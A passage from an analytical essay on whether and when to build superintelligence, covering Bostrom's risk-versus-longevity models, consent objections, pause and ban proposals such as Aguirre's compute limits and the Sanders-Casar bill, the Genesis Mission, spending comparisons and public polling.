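In the forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible morality and that the parts are worth working out separately. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was not satisfied. He compared the view to that of a sociopath who would risk other people's lives to avoid dying, and said earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people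 who might exist thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that present people care about the future too, and that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

Even a modest concern for later generations is enough to reject Bostrom's timing. One commenter recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. These people's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Since many parents would give up far more than a tenth of their lives for their children, the short waits are a poor guide to what people with ordinary concerns would choose.

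Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out among people now alive. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. This argument can't extend to people not yet born, because they have no preferences about when to launch.

### Consent

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom measures well-being instead of asking what people want. He imagines offering the average person a life of 1,000 years in exchange for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He expects most people to refuse even if that chance were only 1 percent. Nobody appears to have surveyed people on this, and the answers might depend heavily on their age and health.

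Häggström insists on informed consent. Requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, which even he thinks goes too far, but he considers it reasonable to require consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He reads Bostrom's silence on this as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, a social planner decides on the operation and the patient's own preferences have no place. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does get to decide, and that someone can still study the tradeoffs to help the patient choose. He thinks the actual decision about superintelligence probably won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he wants to know what different people should push for.

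This reply supports the analysis but doesn't settle who may act on it. A heart patient who accepts a 20 percent risk of death endangers only their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence at the same risk also endangers everyone who refused that risk, including healthy 20-year-olds who would have gained from waiting.

Another commenter used a footnote in the paper to show how much averages can hide. In it, Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. His simplest model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The simplest model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and he left fairness for later in the paper. He also thinks killing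 people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

The average also may not show who gets the treatments. If only one person in ten received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the model would support a launch at any risk below 77 percent, even though the other nine would face that risk and gain nothing. Other readers feared outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom leaves these outcomes out of his calculation, and including them would lower every threshold.

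Some commenters sided with Bostrom. One argued that if a government forcibly delays a cure and he then dies of cancer, it has harmed him, just as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. Another replied that a delayed cure is a lost benefit, not an injury, and that nobody blames a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. A ban is more like the gunman's interference, but the gunman has no good reason to interfere. A government that delays superintelligence to prevent a catastrophe does have a good reason if the danger is real. When Andreessen calls delay murder, he assumes that the danger isn't real, which he would need to prove.

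### How much risk wealth would justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked a similar question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but mainly about income. (He is not the Jones whose model of research appeared earlier.) In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. People can stop using AI at any time and keep the wealth they have gained.

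How long to use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which raises income about 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If the value of extra money declines somewhat faster, which many economists find more realistic, the best choice is to stop after about four and a half years. Income is then 57 percent higher, and the total extinction risk is about 4 percent.

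Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly once Jones allows for AI reducing deaths from other causes. A rich person gains little from a fifth house but may value another healthy year as much as ever. Abundant energy and space travel would therefore justify much less risk than longer life would. Most of the case for accepting a high risk depends on medicine, mainly on treating aging.

### Whether a pause would work

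Bostrom warns that his models treat timing as something people can control, and says they do not by themselves support any particular policy. He lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, and people might lose patience before a later pause that would have helped more. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden advance in AI when it ends. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban.

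One commenter objected that many items on this list describe pauses that fail, which is a reason to design a better one. That is fair for the secret programs and the hardware, since a good agreement would cover both, but the main difficulty is designing an agreement that both China and the United States would keep. Bostrom prefers that a leading company pause for only as long as its lead lasts, because this needs no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up, though that also means it can't last long. When two countries are equally advanced, he sees some hope in a short joint halt to large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

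Häggström had worried that reading Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. But on September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI by a year or two. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. This was a large change from January, when he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, although he still expected AI to cure most diseases within a decade.

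In the simplest form of the delay argument, a two-year slowdown would lead to up to 124 million deaths. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 20 percent, the slowdown would be worth it if it brought the risk below 16 percent. With the actual death rate, bringing it below 19 percent would be enough. So even someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence and doesn't count future generations can favor the slowdown if they think two years of safety work would lower the risk by slightly more than one percentage point.

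## Proposals to obtain the benefits without superintelligence

Amodei's slowdown would delay superintelligence by a year or two. Others want governments to ban it for much longer, or permanently, and to get the cures from the kinds of AI that would remain legal. For the most part, American officials place no limits on superintelligence but want companies to apply their existing models to medicine, energy and other science.

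### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Aguirre has the most detailed plan. It targets systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties described earlier. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes to control them mainly through computing power, because anyone can copy software but the chips that train large models are expensive and come from very few companies. Governments would forbid any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to make or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above a hundredth of either limit.

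By a common estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the limit. Evo 2, a large model of DNA released in 2025, took about a tenth as much as GPT-4, and AlphaFold took far less. Specialized biology models could therefore use much more compute without reaching the limit. The largest general models may have reached it in about 2025, if the compute used to train them has grown fourfold each year since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

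An accounting rule in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* could also make narrow tools illegal. Aguirre counts the computation used to create an original model toward every model that developers make from it. OpenAI built its protein designer for Retro from a small general model. If a company built a similar tool from a model above the computation limit, the tool would be illegal even if it could only write protein sequences.

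The limit on running speed would still allow very powerful systems. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to write each short piece of text. Each piece takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so a copy that writes 100 pieces a second, many times faster than a person, needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Five million such copies could work together within the limit, about as many as in Amodei's country of geniuses. Aguirre concedes that a computing limit probably won't prevent AGI unless it is quite low. For systems below the limit, he relies on licenses and on liability, the duty to pay for harm.

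| System | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | AlphaFold, GPT-4 | Nothing | Sometimes an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | MuZero | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Amodei's virtual biologist | Government approval of a safety plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, a permanent off switch and other safeguards |
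| Above either computing limit | Any model | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A company could still formally get a license for a virtual biologist, but nobody knows how to give the required guarantee, so the licensing requirement amounts to a ban until somebody does.

Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability by convincing an approved auditor that its system is weak, passive, demonstrably safe, or narrow, meaning built for a fixed and limited set of tasks. Using no more than a tenth of the computing limits would also qualify. Because these exemptions make narrow systems cheaper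 to insure and defend in court, they would push companies toward tools before any new agency existed.

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre also proposes a national program of AI for science, run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. He admits that cures will take longer this way, but argues that even the best of them would be of little use if unstable AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society. This argument holds only if the danger is large, so it depends on the same estimate of risk as Bostrom's calculations.

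### The Statement, the bill and the treaties

Aguirre also runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would lift it only once the public strongly supported development and there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch. By July 2026 the count had passed 71,000, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

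The signatories agree on little else. They include the AI researchers Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

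The demand does not mention narrow AI, though a preface says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Several signatories go further. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants tools that help to cure diseases and calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". Moore gives no evidence that the tools would work as fast as superintelligence. Russell describes the Statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Nobody has settled who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

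Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

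The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill have described the systems it would ban in different ways. In their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across most domains. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that covers systems able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. AlphaFold would be legal under either wording. Bengio's Scientist AI, which only answers questions but can do so on any subject, would probably be illegal under the second, though Aguirre would allow it with audits. Prosecutors could even argue that the second wording covers models already on sale, since general models now write software and win medals in mathematics. A law with that wording could ban some of the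 tools that its supporters expect to use in place of superintelligence.

Treaty proposals mostly avoid such definitions by using size as the test. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning all AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. A small program for reading scans would be legal, and no inspector would have to decide whether it is narrow. A treaty can also exempt a larger system because of what it does, but the developer must then prove that the system does nothing else, as in Aguirre's exemptions.

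Size is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A very large weather model would break a size limit, while a small, clever general agent would not. Aaron Scher, who worked on a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that verification is hard partly because benign and dangerous AI are difficult to tell apart. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the group's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines many mechanisms, which the group expects governments to divide among several treaties.

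### Pointing existing models at science

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which brings together the supercomputers, data and scientists of the national laboratories. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" platform for experiments. In such a loop, software proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. This saves time between experiments but does not shorten the experiments themselves.

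Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that 278 projects were chosen from more than 5,000 applications. Only part of the money goes to medicine. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the 33 official challenges include designing weapons components faster, and that the Defense Department expects to contribute more than $1.5 billion over two years.

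The same article reports that the NSF is spending $100 million to prepare scientific data for AI, on the model of the Protein Data Bank. This program is smaller but may matter more for cures. Javorsky's main complaint is that such data is scarce. But measuring a protein structure has typically cost $100,000, so $100 million would pay for only about 1,000 new ones, and the program can mostly just organize data that laboratories already have.

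On October 8, 2026, eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion in software and computing time. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and six smaller pledges. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House did not say what period the pledges cover or how it valued them. A company that prices its own computing time at the retail rate can pledge a lot at little cost to itself. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* reports that it is unclear how scientists will get computing time when paying customers already want more than companies can supply.

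Writing in Townhall in November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, proposed a larger commitment under which each leading developer would use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and ordinary users. The outside evaluators whom companies have agreed to admit would check compliance. Thayer cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40 percent to run their models for any practical purpose, and says the rest goes toward AI that builds its own successors. Meta has already pledged to devote most of its computing power to serving people.

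If 60 percent of computing power now goes to development, Thayer's rule would cut that share to 25 percent. A company would be back at its present amount of development work once its total capacity had grown 2.4-fold, which takes about 15 months if capacity doubles every year. The evaluators would also have trouble telling development from serving customers. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of problems, which involves much the same computation on a chip as answering a customer.

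The rule would not direct any computing power to medicine either, since a company could meet it by serving advertisements and homework help. Thayer separately asks Trump to aim the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before his term ends in January 2029. He thinks computation may now be the bottleneck in medical research. On the figures given earlier, Phase III trials alone take two and a half years, so any cure that met that deadline would already have to be in late trials.

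### What companies and governments spend

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private investment in building superintelligence, 2026 (Javorsky's figure) | $540 billion |
| Anthropic's planned share sale | $58 billion to $64 billion |
| Investment in AI drug discovery, 2025 | $8.4 billion |
| US National Cancer Institute, 2025 | $7.2 billion |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | Over $5 billion |
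| Isomorphic Labs, funds raised in November 2026 | $5 billion |
| Genesis Mission, company pledges of October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The company pledges amount to less than 0.5 percent of Javorsky's figure for superintelligence. Anthropic's pledge is about 0.25 percent of the minimum it hoped to raise from investors.

The top figure overstates spending on development, because companies also use the data centers it includes to answer customers' questions and run scientific software. If only 60 percent of the money counts as development, as Thayer's estimate suggests, the total is still $324 billion, or 135 times the companies' pledges.

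A ban would not necessarily make hundreds of billions of dollars available for medicine. Investors fund general AI because they expect to sell it to nearly every business, and most would put their money into something else if governments banned it. But a tax of even 2 percent on the $540 billion would more than double the National Cancer Institute's budget, and a government could collect it without a ban.

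### Whether a ban would hold

In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. He sees no clear test for telling current AI from superintelligence, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale.

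Kaplan was replying to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, and that satellites can see the largest data centers. Kaplan answers that a data center might instead be streaming films or processing orders for Amazon.

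Kaplan is right about satellites, but his objection is weaker against Aguirre's plan, which puts the controls in the chips. Chips can be designed not to work in a large cluster, or to stop working unless a regulator renews their permission. Film streaming doesn't need the same chips or such dense connections between them. Kaplan's point about definitions is harder to answer. It applies to the Sanders bill and also to Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems, because a company could train a general model to answer only biology questions and call it narrow. Auditors would need to test whether someone could easily remove the restriction. Anyone who has a current model's files can often do this.

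A fixed limit on computation also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a system that now needs 10^28 FLOP would fit under Aguirre's limit in about two years. He would let an international agency lower the limit, but concedes that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure. Miotti expects something similar within a decade and sees this as a reason to act soon.

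A ban in one country would not be enough, because developers could move. Aguirre proposes that the United States pause first, with the pause open to being lifted if other countries refused to follow. China, the United States and the other countries that make advanced chips would then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Miotti suggests export controls and sanctions against countries that do not join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, and calls for strict enforcement.

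Work on these proposals cannot begin while the American government opposes them. Trump has dismissed worries about AI safety as a hoax and says that tougher rules would make the United States lose the race with China. Even if a president supported the proposals, the United States and China would each need a way to detect secret projects in the other country.

A ban on superintelligence would be more likely to last if narrow tools worked well. If they provide most of the medical benefit, a country that keeps to the ban gives up little medical progress, and its main temptation to cheat is military or economic power. If only superintelligence can reverse aging, every government with an elderly population has another reason to break the ban. Public funding for narrow tools would therefore help a ban last, as well as provide benefits that people hoped to get from superintelligence.

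### Protection against other dangers

Kaplan's other main argument is that a ban might block the tools people need to survive. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, he writes, but the same AI might quickly produce a vaccine, or even a single vaccine against all such threats. He makes the same argument about asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of supply chains.

His examples differ in how much they depend on superintelligence. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, so asteroid defense mainly needs telescopes, rockets and early warning. For COVID-19, designing a vaccine took far less time than testing and making it. A universal vaccine is a better example, because nobody knows how to make one and a more intelligent system might find a way. But a system that only proposed designs could do that work, and Aguirre would license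 such a system.

The benefits Kaplan reports from his own university also come from present AI, not superintelligence. He says Stanford researchers in fields from physics to drug discovery told him AI was transforming their work, and he credits "merely the current early wave of AI systems". He also names self-driving cars, which use narrow AI, as a way to prevent most traffic deaths. A ban that covered only systems more capable than today's models would allow all of this, but the broader wording in the Sanders summary might not.

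His case is stronger when the danger is itself an AI system. He thinks the only protection from malevolent AI is benevolent AI. If one country secretly built a superintelligence that could break into computers everywhere, countries that had obeyed the ban would have only weaker systems to defend themselves with. Supporters of a ban can reply that an open race produces more such systems, built with less care. Which risk is greater depends on how reliably inspectors could find a secret project, and no one has yet tried to inspect AI development on that scale.

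### What polls have asked

| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How companies should develop "superhuman AI" | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
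| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Whether to pause more powerful AI to reduce risks, or continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | The pace of AI in general | People favor slowing down; very few want to stop |

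The oldest of these polls, reported in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, found a majority against superintelligence before the incidents of 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported the bill. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) shows a wider gap on a general pause, with 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right in favor. Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and between 45 and 51 percent in every country wanted a pause. These results are consistent with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), because people can want slower AI and no superintelligence without wanting to stop AI altogether.

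The Future of Life Institute's poll is the only one of these that tested the promised benefits in detail. Interviewers first described superhuman AI as far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 58 percent then called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop it, and 56 percent said the same of space exploration. Cures evidently appealed to more people than the larger promise of ending death, since 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people and works autonomously.

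The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll by saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who wanted it developed as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette classed 16 percent as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under present conditions and another 16 percent as ambiguous, so the 64 percent in the table is a fairer measure of opposition.

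None of the published questions offered narrow AI as an alternative. Supporters of a ban may assume that narrow tools will bring the same cures just as soon, and opponents that only superintelligence will bring them. To learn what people would choose, a pollster would have to state the possible delay, for example by offering a choice between a cure for Alzheimer's in 2050 from narrow tools and one in 2035 from a superintelligence with a stated risk of catastrophe.
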